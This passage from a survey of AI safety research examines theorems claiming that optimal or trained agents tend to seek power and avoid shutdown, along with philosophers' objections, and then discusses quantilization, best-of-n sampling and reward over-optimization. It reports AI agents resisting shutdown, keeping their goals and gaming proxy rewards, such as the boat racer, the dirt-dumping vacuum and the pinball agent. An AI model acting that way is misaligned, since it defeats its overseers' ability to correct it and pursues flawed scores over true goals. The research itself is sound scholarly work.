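The result depends on the number of possible endings. The chess robot has only two: being off, and being on with the switch disabled. Each gets the higher reward in half of all permutations, so the theorem shows no tendency either way. The robot in the original example disabled its switch because of its particular reward function. If it could settle into any of ten activities after disabling the switch, shutdown would be best in only 1 of 11 permutations.

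The number of possible endings depends on the modeller's choices. In their example of the video game Pac-Man, Turner and colleagues assume that the "game over" screen shows the final position, so a player who survives can reach thousands of different endings. On AXRP, Daniel Filan asked what would happen if every game ended on the same screen. Turner replied that agents maximizing average reward would then have no general tendency to stay alive. Filan took this as a sign that such agents are a poor model of what smart agents would do, and Turner agreed that one would have to look at agents with a discount factor slightly below 1.

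Optimal policies do not always seek POWER. For example, a person might be able to teleport to every place on Earth except one, and could spend a step upgrading the teleporter to reach that place too. The upgrade would increase their power, but for most destinations it would waste time. In a similar example from Turner and colleagues, an action that leads to a POWER of 2/3 is twice as likely to be optimal as one that leads to a POWER of 3/4.

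Many pairs of actions have no copy relation in either direction, so the theorems don't rank them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds a similar limit in a more abstract model from decision theory. He concludes that the claim that power is useful for many goals has some truth but may predict little, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power.

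### Keeping options open and taking resources

Both theorems concern an agent that avoids closing off its own options. Omohundro worried that it would also take things other people need. Turner and colleagues only "conjecture" that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and they say they do not yet understand when seeking POWER disempowers others. Thorstad observes that they offer little argument for the conjecture.

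Their model contains only one agent, so it can't show whether that agent gains power at other people's expense. Any people in the environment appear only in the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. An agent could gain POWER by inventing something that gives everyone more options or by taking options from someone else, and both would count the same way under the definition.

On AXRP, Turner described preliminary work with Jacob Stavrianos on games in which the players' payoffs always add up to a constant. If each player is already responding to the others as well as possible, their powers add up to that constant. Otherwise the total is higher. For example, two bad chess players each have the power to beat the other by playing perfectly. As players improve, the total falls, and one player's gain becomes another's loss. Turner had no formal result for situations in which everyone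 can gain. He expected the easy ways to gain power to involve taking it from people, since many people already compete for power and have presumably used up the easy ways that don't.

He also pointed to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose agent does take resources from regions where people might live. Their MIRI model doesn't count how many goals lead to this behavior, and the later theorems, which do count goals, don't include resources. Both leave out one of the oldest reasons to expect an AI to take resources, which is that it needs computing power to work out answers. Filan gave the example of a machine that needs a great many computers to calculate digits of pi. An optimal policy writes down the correct digits without having to calculate them, so the model leaves out the machine's need for computers.

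### Agents that fall short of optimal

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption that the agent acts optimally. (Prasad Tadepalli was Turner's doctoral adviser and a co-author of the earlier paper.) They consider any rule that takes in a parameter, such as a utility function, and gives the probability of each outcome. They require that changing the parameter can redirect the rule from one set of outcomes to another.

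Let A be a small set of outcomes, such as shutdown, and B a larger one. A rule is n-retargetable from A to B if there are n permutations that meet three conditions:

1. Whenever a parameter makes the rule favour A, each permutation turns it into one that makes the rule favour B.
2. The permuted parameters are among those under consideration.
3. Different permutations never lead to the same parameter.

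Turner and Tadepalli prove that if a rule is n-retargetable, then among the permuted versions of any parameter, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. The proof is the swapping argument from the three-state example. The theorem strengthens the earlier result, which guaranteed only that at least as many would favour the larger set as the smaller one. It also confirms a guess by Turner and colleagues that 500 times as many options would mean at least 500 times as many reward functions in favour.

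They work through several decision rules for Pac-Man, who can die immediately or go on to reach a cherry or an apple. The table shows the results of five of these rules for each of the six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes.

| Rule | Orderings that favour survival | Orderings that favour death | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the outcome with the highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
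| Choose the outcome with the lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random, with much higher probability for higher utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Choose at random and ignore utility | 6 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that tries to do as badly as possible survives as often as one that tries to do well, and an agent with no goal always favours survival. This tendency arises because more outcomes involve survival than death, and it does not depend on intelligence. The theorem would not apply to a rule that always chose death, because no change of parameter could make it choose anything else.

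Intelligence matters when outcomes are hard to reach. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, most possible final screens lie outside the first room, so a planner that picks the final screen it ranks highest usually has to leave. DQN, an early deep learning algorithm, never learned to get out, and no choice of reward could have made it leave. Turner and Tadepalli then imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms. It may stay to collect the key in the first room if keys are worth more than swords, but it leaves to get a sword if the two rewards are swapped. They speculate from such cases that better training methods will be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

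The tendency does not always favour survival, because it depends on what the parameter assigns value to, as well as on the environment. Suppose the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* will die unless it climbs down a ladder, which is one of five possible actions. If the parameter scores final outcomes, most permutations favour the ladder, because far more outcomes lie beyond it. If the parameter scores the actions themselves, four permutations favour another action for each one that favours the ladder, and the player usually dies. Turner said on AXRP that if goals can assign any value to any complete history of actions and observations in a deterministic world, equal numbers of them favour each action.

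### Goals that fit the training

Counting all permutations leaves out the effect of training, which influences an agent's goal by rewarding some behaviour and not other behaviour. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar, then at DeepMind, therefore count only the goals that training does not rule out. They define this "training-compatible goal set" as every reward function for which the trained agent's actions were optimal in all the states it visited during training.

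The set can contain very different goals. In the video game CoinRun, developers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Getting the coin and reaching the end were both goals that fit that training perfectly. When the developers moved the coin, the agent ran to the end instead of to the coin.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal from a set in which every goal is equally likely. They then put the agent in a new state where one action shuts it down and the others don't. Their theorem also assumes that rewards are never negative, that the agent can't get from the new state back to any state it saw in training, and that the discount factor is high enough for the agent to keep returning to at least one state for a total of more than one discounted visit. If n states meet this last condition, then at least n times as many permuted goals lead the agent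 to avoid shutdown as lead it to accept shutdown. If there are no ties, that is at least n/(n + 1) of the permuted goals.

Shutdown gives its reward only once in this model, whereas in the 2021 model an agent that has been shut down keeps collecting the shutdown state's reward. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent can reach a room in two steps and stay there. Staying there counts as 9 visits after discounting, measured from the step at which shutdown would give its reward. If shutdown is worth 20 and the room is worth 1 per visit, the agent accepts shutdown, because 20 is more than 9. If the two values are swapped, shutdown is worth 1 and the room is worth 20 per visit, or 180 in total, so the agent stays on. With nine such rooms, at least nine permuted goals favour staying on for each one that favours shutdown.

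The swapped goal counts only if it still fits the agent's behavior in training. Krakovna and Kramar reason that it does, because the agent never visited the states whose rewards have changed. Their argument seems to need an assumption they don't list. If the agent could have gone to the room during training but stayed away, raising the room's reward to 20 might make staying away a mistake, and the new goal would no longer explain what the agent did. The problem doesn't arise in CoinRun, because no move in a training level leads to a level with the coin somewhere else.

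## Do the power-seeking theorems apply to trained AI systems?

The theorems concern the proportion of goals that favor seeking power in a model that researchers have specified. Applying them to a real AI system requires justifying the model, showing that training produces goals in roughly those proportions, and showing that the resulting agent would want power badly enough to do serious harm. Critics have disputed each of these steps, and Turner, who led the work on the best-known theorems, has become a critic himself.

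### Redrawing the states

In the earlier example, an agent could shut down or settle in A or B, and shutdown was best in 2 of the 6 orderings of the rewards. Suppose the agent is a robot that can shut itself down in the kitchen, the hall or the garage, and the modeller counts these as three separate states. There are now five possible endings and 120 ways to assign five different rewards to them. One of the three shutdown states gets the top reward in 72 of the 120, or 60%. Shutdown is now best for most goals, although the robot has the same alternatives to it as before.

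Thorstad turns this into an objection with a case he calls Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state at Turner and colleagues' junction with a large network of states, each standing for something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave the network. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either of the two rooms. Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that, for most reward distributions and at every discount factor, entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as entering either room.

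Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem have two possible answers, both with drawbacks. They can accept that most agents would retire to Dreamland, but then designers could remove the threat by telling agents about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states hardly differ and would value them alike. This second answer seems right, and it also fixes the robot example, because shutdown is again best in a third of the orderings if the three shutdown states always share one reward. But the conclusion then depends on a judgement about what agents care about, which the theorem was supposed to avoid.

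The first answer may have smaller drawbacks than Thorstad suggests. An agent in Dreamland is still running and making choices, so Dreamland is an alternative to shutdown rather than another way to represent it. An operator who needs a machine to stop might not be satisfied if it entered Dreamland instead.

The same difficulty had come up in an earlier online exchange between Turner and a reader. The reader proposed adding a log of the agent's past actions to every state. The log affects nothing else in the world, but it makes any two histories end in different states. The states then form a tree that branches equally everywhere, and if rewards are drawn independently from one distribution, every state has the same POWER.

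In a two-step version, the robot first shuts down or stays on, and then presses left or right. If it is on, left leads to A and right leads to B, but if it is off, the press has no effect. Without the log there are three endings, and shutdown is best in a third of the orderings. The log makes "off, then left" and "off, then right" count as different endings, so there are four, and shutdown is best in half of the orderings.

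Turner agreed that the tendency disappears for most goals over the logged states. But he replied that people want things in the rest of the world, rather than picking goals at random from all those that could depend on an action log. The tendency returns for goals about the rest of the world, he argued. He also found the log unnatural, since it would have to keep recording the "actions" of a machine that had already blown up. The reader answered that any deterministic world whose past can be worked out from its present already contains such a log, except when two actions have the same effect. Both suggested that giving more weight to simple goals might restore the tendency, although Turner doubted that this was obvious.

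In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a 2019 post that explained the work to forum readers, Turner argued that no reasonable model would have most agents agreeing to deactivation, provided that a single state represents deactivation. In a review below the post, John Wentworth saw a more basic problem with the model. He argued that an MDP of this kind treats the whole world as one object without parts, which makes it hard even to define a resource, or to say that two agents are competing for one.

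Wentworth preferred to start from the structure of the world. A real-time strategy game contains many units and buildings, but players can create or destroy any of them by spending resources, so over long periods only a few resource counts matter. Agents that want to control anything distant will compete for those few quantities, whatever they want to do with them. This would explain convergence without depending on how anyone counts states. Turner agreed and added that such a theory might identify which goals lead agents to seek which resources. Wentworth's argument was only a sketch, though, and no theorem supported it.

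### Which goals does training produce?

Even if researchers agree on the set of states, the share of permutations that favour an outcome is not the probability of that outcome. Thorstad gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street, robbing her, blackmailing her and murdering her, which he values at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Helping gets the top value in only 6 of the 24 permutations of these values, and a crime gets it in the other 18. Adding more crimes would raise the share of permutations that favour crime, but it would not make Thorstad more likely to commit one. His values were shaped by his upbringing and his capacity to learn, which do not make every permutation equally likely.

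In an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad calls the underlying problem designer neutrality. People want to know what will happen given the choices designers will actually make, but a count over all permutations shows at most that designers need to exercise some judgement.

Turner's 2019 post replies to this with an analogy. If you had good formal reasons to think that typing random strings would usually blow up your computer and kill you, you wouldn't start typing your thesis just because you weren't planning to type random strings. You would wait until you understood what caused the explosions. This is a fair argument for caution when nobody understands how training sets an agent's goals, but it doesn't supply the missing probability, and it weakens as people learn more about training.

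On 16 May 2023, Turner added a note at the top of the post. He called the post beautiful and correct in its narrow technical claims, but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions in reinforcement learning, and he expected it to harm readers' intuitions unless they had first absorbed his later essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. An optimal policy maximizes reward by definition, but in real training the algorithm uses reward as a signal to adjust the agent, and the trained agent may pursue something else or nothing in particular.

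Turner was less critical of his 2022 follow-up with Tadepalli, which he credited with moving away from optimal policies and treating reward functions more realistically. Its theorem can treat the reward function as a setting of the training process, without assuming that the trained agent wants reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that different settings would train different internal goals into an agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, most settings would produce agents that tend to seek power. Thorstad objects that this speculation goes well beyond what they proved and needs a separate argument. A claim about "most" settings also raises the earlier problem again, because designers do not choose settings at random.

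Krakovna and Kramar tried to account for training by counting only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. Thorstad objects to their assumption that all such goals are equally likely. Suppose you come across an unattended albino snake for the first time. You could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. If your past behaviour didn't constrain what you did in new situations, then for every goal that led you to walk away, there would be equally likely goals that led you to do each of the other things. But someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino one. Thorstad argues that current AI systems also learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases with high but imperfect reliability.

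How much this matters depends on how strongly training favours some goals over others, which the theorem does not address. In the example with nine rooms, for each permuted goal that leads the agent to accept shutdown, at least nine lead it to avoid shutdown. If all these goals are equally likely, the agent accepts shutdown at most 10% of the time. If training made each goal that leads to acceptance 90 times as likely as each of its nine counterparts, the figure could be as high as 91%.

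The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin shows that training can fail to settle even a simple goal. Thorstad accepts that such failures happen, but notes that many of the known examples involve very simple systems. He also accepts that developers may give AI systems too little experience of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks during training. If so, developers can add more such experience to the training data.

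### How strongly would an agent want power?

The strongest of the three claims Thorstad separates is that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. An agent might find power useful, and even pursue some of it, without going that far. Few people try to rule the world, both because they expect to fail and because they find the prospect unappealing.

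A theorem about shutdown answers the objection that people could simply switch off a machine that was trying to take over, but it does not support the stronger claim that a machine would try. The tendency to seek POWER does not support that claim either, because an agent whose goal was to benefit humanity or save the whales could also want a better position from which to achieve it. An agent that wants to keep its options open may even have a reason not to disempower people, because a world with fewer agents to deal with might offer fewer options.

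Defenders usually fill the gap by arguing that the agent's goals will be misaligned. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or have another goal that could become valuable enough to outweigh it. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

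That exchange is weak evidence of what an agent would do, since a system can describe the right action in conversation and then take a different one. Thorstad's 2024 paper itself distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation. Experiments that give language models an actual shutdown command provide more direct evidence.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne share the doubt about strength. In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, they compare AI systems with nation-states. A state may seek power without obliterating its competitors, perhaps because it places at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

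The best answer to this comes from Benson-Tilsen and Soares's older resource model. Their agent could gain 20 units of utility by taking a region's resources, and it took them if its concern for the region was worth less than 20. A modest concern for people therefore protects them only when the gains from ignoring it are also modest. Whether a very capable agent would have more to gain, and whether its concern would grow as much, depend on its particular goals.

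### Starting from decision theory

Some philosophers have examined Bostrom's original thesis without MDPs. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2025) asks what it means to say that acquiring resources "promotes" an agent's goal. The natural answer is that it makes success more likely than it would be under some baseline, but Sharadin shows that the obvious baselines fail. For example, if the baseline is doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal, even for a job applicant who is certain to be hired as long as he does nothing.

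Sharadin favours naming the alternative each time. For a robot whose only goal is to bring you milk as soon as possible, buying up the dairy industry might promote that goal compared with sitting still, but not compared with walking to the shop. So the claim that extreme resource acquisition promotes almost any goal is incomplete without a stated alternative. He concludes that Bostrom's worrying conclusion is supported neither by this account nor by its main rival, on which promotion depends on the fit between action and goal. His criticism has less force against the theorems, which already compare one specified action with another.

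In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2025) makes such comparisons for an agent whose desires we know nothing about. He assigns each possible world a degree of desirability at random, independently of the others. The expected desirability is the same for every world, and the actual value is as likely to fall a given amount above that average as below it. The agent then maximizes expected utility. In any one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, each act is equally likely to be the better one.

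Some biases appear in richer choices. The first favours acts that leave less to chance. A gamble's value is an average over several possible results, so it is rarely extreme, and an option usually needs an extreme value to beat several others. Suppose two acts each have one certain result and a third is a fair coin toss between two other results. If desirability follows a normal distribution, the coin toss is the best of the three about 30% of the time, and each certain act about 35%.

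The second bias is towards keeping one's present desires. An agent will later choose between a and b, and can first change its desires so that it would choose a. If it keeps its desires, it will get whichever option it now likes better. It is therefore comparing the better of two possibilities with a single one, and if the values it assigns to all three have the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times in three. The third bias, towards having more choices later, has the same cause. If an agent must eventually take one of ten prizes, and each day it can take that day's prize or wait, the first prize is its favourite only one time in ten, so it usually waits.

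Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement. He uses a game of Russian roulette to show that an agent may have to risk death to have more choices later. A safe option guarantees survival and ends the game. Pulling the trigger carries a one-in-six risk of death, but a survivor gets to choose again. Most plans in this game involve pulling the trigger at least once, so an agent with random desires will probably do so. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

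Even the bias towards keeping one's desires, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible, is open to dispute. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take a necessary means to a goal it has. Once it abandons a goal, it no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to take a means to it. Giving up a goal for no good reason may be a mistake about ends, but Bostrom's thesis concerns only means. This argument shows a gap in the claim that rationality alone protects goals, but it doesn't obviously affect Gallow's agent, which judges a change to its desires in advance, by the desires it still has.

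Tarsney also starts from ignorance, but his conclusion is somewhat more favorable to the claim that agents seek power. His agent moves through a finite decision tree towards one of at least three outcomes and maximizes expected utility. Its utility function is random, but he makes weaker assumptions about the randomness than Gallow does. He assumes that swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change a utility function's probability, that no range of utility functions is excluded, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent among all outcomes. He identifies an agent's power with the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. He then compares different ways for one option to offer a larger set than another.

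| Option 1 gives more power than option 2 if its lotteries… | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| include all of option 2's lotteries and some others | Is more likely to choose option 1 |
| extend beyond option 2's in every direction | Almost certainly chooses option 1 |
| include a relabelled copy of option 2's and some others | Is at least as likely to choose option 1, but not always more likely |
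| extend beyond a relabelled copy of option 2's in every direction | Is more likely to choose option 1 |

The case for survival is stronger in Tarsney's model than in Gallow's. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, over what happens without it. With some idealization, an agent that survives can get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options too. The two philosophers differ because Gallow's worlds include the agent's own choices, so being dead and being alive but idle can differ in value even if everything else turns out the same. Tarsney assigns value only to the final outcome. Turner and the reader with the action log disagreed over a similar point. Tarsney's argument also avoids the problem of counting shutdown states, because it compares what the agent can do in each case, not the number of states.

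However, many pairs of options fit none of the four descriptions, and Tarsney proves that no ranking could cover them all. Suppose there are four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A second option lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves each of the others at 1/6. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the others equally gets an outcome it likes with probability 1 under the first option and 5/6 under the second. For an agent that likes only one outcome, the probabilities are 1/3 and 1/2. Which option gives more useful power depends on which kind of agent is more common, and that is unknown when the agents' goals are unknown.

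Tarsney's exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximizer would prefer any other position to it, and many would accept large sacrifices or risks to get it. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. The thesis would therefore help a good deal in predicting the behavior of AI agents with a realistic chance of such control. It would help much less with agents in a world like the present one, where seeking power is risky and nobody can expect to gain absolute power. Tarsney does not argue that real AI systems will have random goals, but he points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent has power-seeking tendencies would be more than enough to worry about.

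## Does limiting optimization protect against a flawed goal?

Most of the agents in the power-seeking theorems choose whatever scores highest. If the score leaves something out, the top-ranked action may be one that exploits the omission. The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor designed at MIRI, limits optimization by sampling an action at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution, ranked by estimated utility. MIRI suggested a distribution that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. The agent would then favor actions with good estimated results while staying close to what people do.

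### How a quantilizer limits hidden costs

The designers supply a base distribution γ, a utility estimate for each action, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The agent ranks the actions from highest estimated utility to lowest and works down the list until their total probability under γ reaches q. It then samples one of these actions, choosing each action a with probability γ(a)/q, except that if the last action would take the total past q, only the part of its probability that fits counts. With q = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it maximizes estimated utility over the actions in that distribution.

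The vacuum robot earns reward for collecting dirt. Suppose people clean normally 90% of the time, clean thoroughly 9.9% of the time, and dump the dirt out and clean it up again 0.1% of the time. Thorough cleaning collects more dirt than normal cleaning, and dumping collects the most. Dumping also does 1 unit of harm that the reward leaves out.

| q | Cleans normally | Cleans thoroughly | Dumps dirt | Expected hidden cost |
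|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 99% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

Taylor's guarantee covers any hidden cost c(a) that is never negative. Since the quantilizer never gives an action a probability above γ(a)/q, its expected hidden cost satisfies:

expected cost ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a)

The last sum is the expected cost of sampling from the base distribution. With q = 0.01 and a base cost of 0.001, the bound is 0.1. The robot reaches this bound because its one costly action is also its top-ranked action. The designers need to know only that the base distribution has a low average cost, not which actions are costly.

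No rule with the same bound on hidden cost gets more estimated utility than a quantilizer. To keep that bound for every possible cost function, a rule must give each action a probability of at most γ(a)/q, where γ(a) is the action's base probability, because any action above that limit could carry all the hidden cost. Within those limits, a rule gets the most estimated utility by giving the top-ranked actions as much probability as allowed, which is what a quantilizer does.

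MIRI described quantilization as a formal version of "satisficing", or settling for an option that is good enough. An ordinary satisficer might build a maximizer, because doing so is an effective way to reach almost any threshold. A quantilizer will rarely build one if that action is rare enough in the base distribution. However, *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its sampling rule when it improves itself or builds new agents. If the base distribution described the work of AI engineers, building a maximizer might also be a common action.

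### Where the guarantee fails

The bound is a multiple of the base cost, so it is useless if the base distribution is unsafe. Suppose a catastrophe costs 1 and people's actions have an expected hidden cost of 0.02. With q = 0.01 the bound is 2, which is more than the catastrophe costs, so it doesn't rule one out. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from and how anyone would choose an acceptable risk. Lowering q seems to improve performance while raising the risk, and the eventual failure may be sudden. The vacuum robot's measured score, for example, rises with each row of the table.

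Rare catastrophes are also hard to rule out from data. If a record of 1,000 human actions contains no catastrophe, the true rate could still be about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise that to 30%.

Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. An agent that makes 20 decisions in a row, each with q = 0.5, can make a particular sequence of actions 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely as the base distribution does. If the total cost is the sum of each action's own cost, the bound still holds, because each cost at most doubles. But it can fail when actions cause harm in combination, as a series of ordinary trades might if together they crashed a market. The agent could instead quantilize over whole plans, which would restore the factor of 2 but allow much less optimization of each decision.

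The proof also fails if hidden costs can be negative, meaning that some actions have hidden benefits. Suppose 99% of base actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 1% have a hidden cost of 99. The average cost is zero, so the base distribution looks harmless. If the harmful actions also rank highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 always takes one of them, at a cost of 99.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) works out the best strategy under different assumptions about what a reward leaves out. He divides true performance into an explicit reward that designers write down and an implicit reward that they don't. He also assumes that human demonstrations, on average, don't score too badly on the implicit reward.

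| Possible values of the implicit reward | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Limited above, unlimited below | Quantilize |
| Limited below, unlimited above | Maximize the explicit reward or imitate people, depending on the numbers |
| Unlimited in both directions | Imitate people |

In the last case, any departure from imitation could be arbitrarily bad. Quantilization is therefore best suited to tasks where factors left out of the score can make an action much worse, but not much better, than its score suggests.

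### Corrupted rewards and simple games

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) used quantilization for agents that observe the wrong reward. The researchers, from the Australian National University and DeepMind, cited Taylor's paper and thanked her for comments. IJCAI, an established AI conference, accepted a shorter version. The paper adds to an MDP a corruption function that turns the true reward in each state into the reward the agent observes. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game circles a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race.

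If the observed reward can be corrupted in any way, no agent can learn the true reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. Their quantilizer explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. It needs no human demonstrations because it relies on good states outnumbering corrupt ones.

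Suppose one state in 1,000 is corrupt and rewards run from 0 to 1. The best threshold is then about 0.968. At least 32 states pass it, so the agent has at most about a 3% chance of choosing the corrupt one. Its average true reward is at least 0.968 × 0.968, which is within about 0.06 of the maximum. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes expected reward can miss out on almost all of the true reward.

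Everitt and colleagues tested quantilizers on a grid of 25 squares. One square had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and up to four goal squares had a true reward of 0.9. Each agent ran 100 times for a million steps. With four goal squares, Q-learning earned an average true reward of 0.009, while a quantilizer with δ = 0.8 earned 0.765. With one goal square, the same quantilizer earned only 0.049. Choosing evenly between that square and the corrupt one would have averaged 0.45, so the quantilizer apparently did not choose evenly. For settings where an agent can't stay in one rewarding state, Everitt and colleagues define a more general quantilizer, but they call it unsuitable for practical use because it would first have to estimate the value of every fixed policy.

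Carey tested quantilizers in a paper for the SafeML workshop at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, although its header suggests the main conference. He modified three standard tasks so that the proxy reward differed from true performance. He then trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction of human demonstrations, ranked by proxy reward.

| Task | Proxy reward | Demonstrations | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
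|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill and missed the finish | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Forward lean | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball | Game score | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat the maximizers on all three tasks. They clearly beat the imitation baseline only in Hopper, though the abstract claims that quantilization beats the baselines on these tasks. According to Carey's theory, quantilization should have done best in Video Pinball, the only task where the implicit reward has an upper limit. Carey notes that a quantilizer trained this way only approximates the one in the theorems. There may also have been too little data, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games.

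Few researchers have followed up this work. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page lists 19 posts from 2015 to 2025 and describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In academic work, Turner and Tadepalli cite Taylor and include quantilization among the decision rules that their power-seeking results cover. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) also cites her. Carey reports that Nikhil Mishra, Pieter Abbeel and Igor Mordatch independently rediscovered the idea in 2017, when they were using a learned model of the world to plan actions. The model's prediction of how well a plan would do was their equivalent of the flawed reward.

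### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling, a common technique for language models, has almost the same guarantee. A model writes n responses to a prompt, and a reward model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, scores them. The system returns the highest-scoring response.

Best-of-n can select a response only if it is among the n drafts. If each draft has a probability p of being that response, the probability that it appears at least once is at most np. Best-of-n therefore makes no response more than n times as likely as it is in a single draft, so its expected hidden cost is at most n times the base cost. For n = 100 and a base cost of 0.001, the bound is 0.1, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

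The two methods still choose differently. Best-of-100 favours the very highest scores, but there is a 37% chance that none of its drafts falls in the top 1%. On average, its winner is at the 99th percentile, while the quantilizer's choice is at the 99.5th. This fits Taylor's proof that quantilizers get the most utility for a given limit.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as n grows. The three OpenAI researchers cited both Taylor and Everitt's group for ways to reduce over-optimization, but they studied best-of-n as a way to optimize rather than as a safeguard. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This model labelled the data used to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

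As n rose, the gold score first improved and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score R with the formula R = d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the proxy model and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the original. They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. Under the formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Larger proxy models and more training data allowed more optimization before the decline. The factor-of-n limit still holds at n = 60,000, but it allows a bad response to become 60,000 times as likely.

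### What a KL penalty leaves open

Developers also use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce high-scoring responses. They usually subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the trained model's KL divergence from the original model. KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely training has made each response.

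Because this is an average, a small KL divergence can hide an enormous increase for one rare response. The table compares two policies that limit each increase to a factor of 100 with a policy that leaves the original almost unchanged but gives a one-in-a-billion response 1% of the time. The last column shows χ² divergence, which averages the ratio itself, minus 1, instead of its logarithm. (The first two rows assume that many responses are possible and that no scores tie.)

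| Policy | Largest increase in any response's probability | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 100 times | 4.6 | 99 |
| Best of 100 | 100 times | 3.6 | 49 |
| Original, plus one rare response 1% of the time | 10 million times | 0.15 | 100,000 |

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, a policy can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence from the original policy while being no more useful. For example, if the rare response in the table scores 1,000 too high, giving it 1% of the time raises the average score by 10. If another response scores 100,000 too high but is 10,000 times rarer, giving it 0.01% of the time also adds 10, but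 the KL divergence drops to about 0.002.

Kwa and colleagues also studied choosing at random among responses that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold amounts to quantilizing with a smaller q. If the errors are independent of utility and have a sufficiently heavier tail than utility does, the average utility of the chosen responses returns to its original level as the threshold rises, because the highest scores are nearly all due to error. Extreme quantilizing then neither helps nor harms on average. If the errors are independent and have very light tails, utility can instead rise without limit.

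They do not cite Taylor, and they describe the threshold rule as a possible model of a satisficing agent. This doesn't prove that they reached the rule independently. Later in 2024, Kwa wrote a LessWrong post tagged "quantilization".

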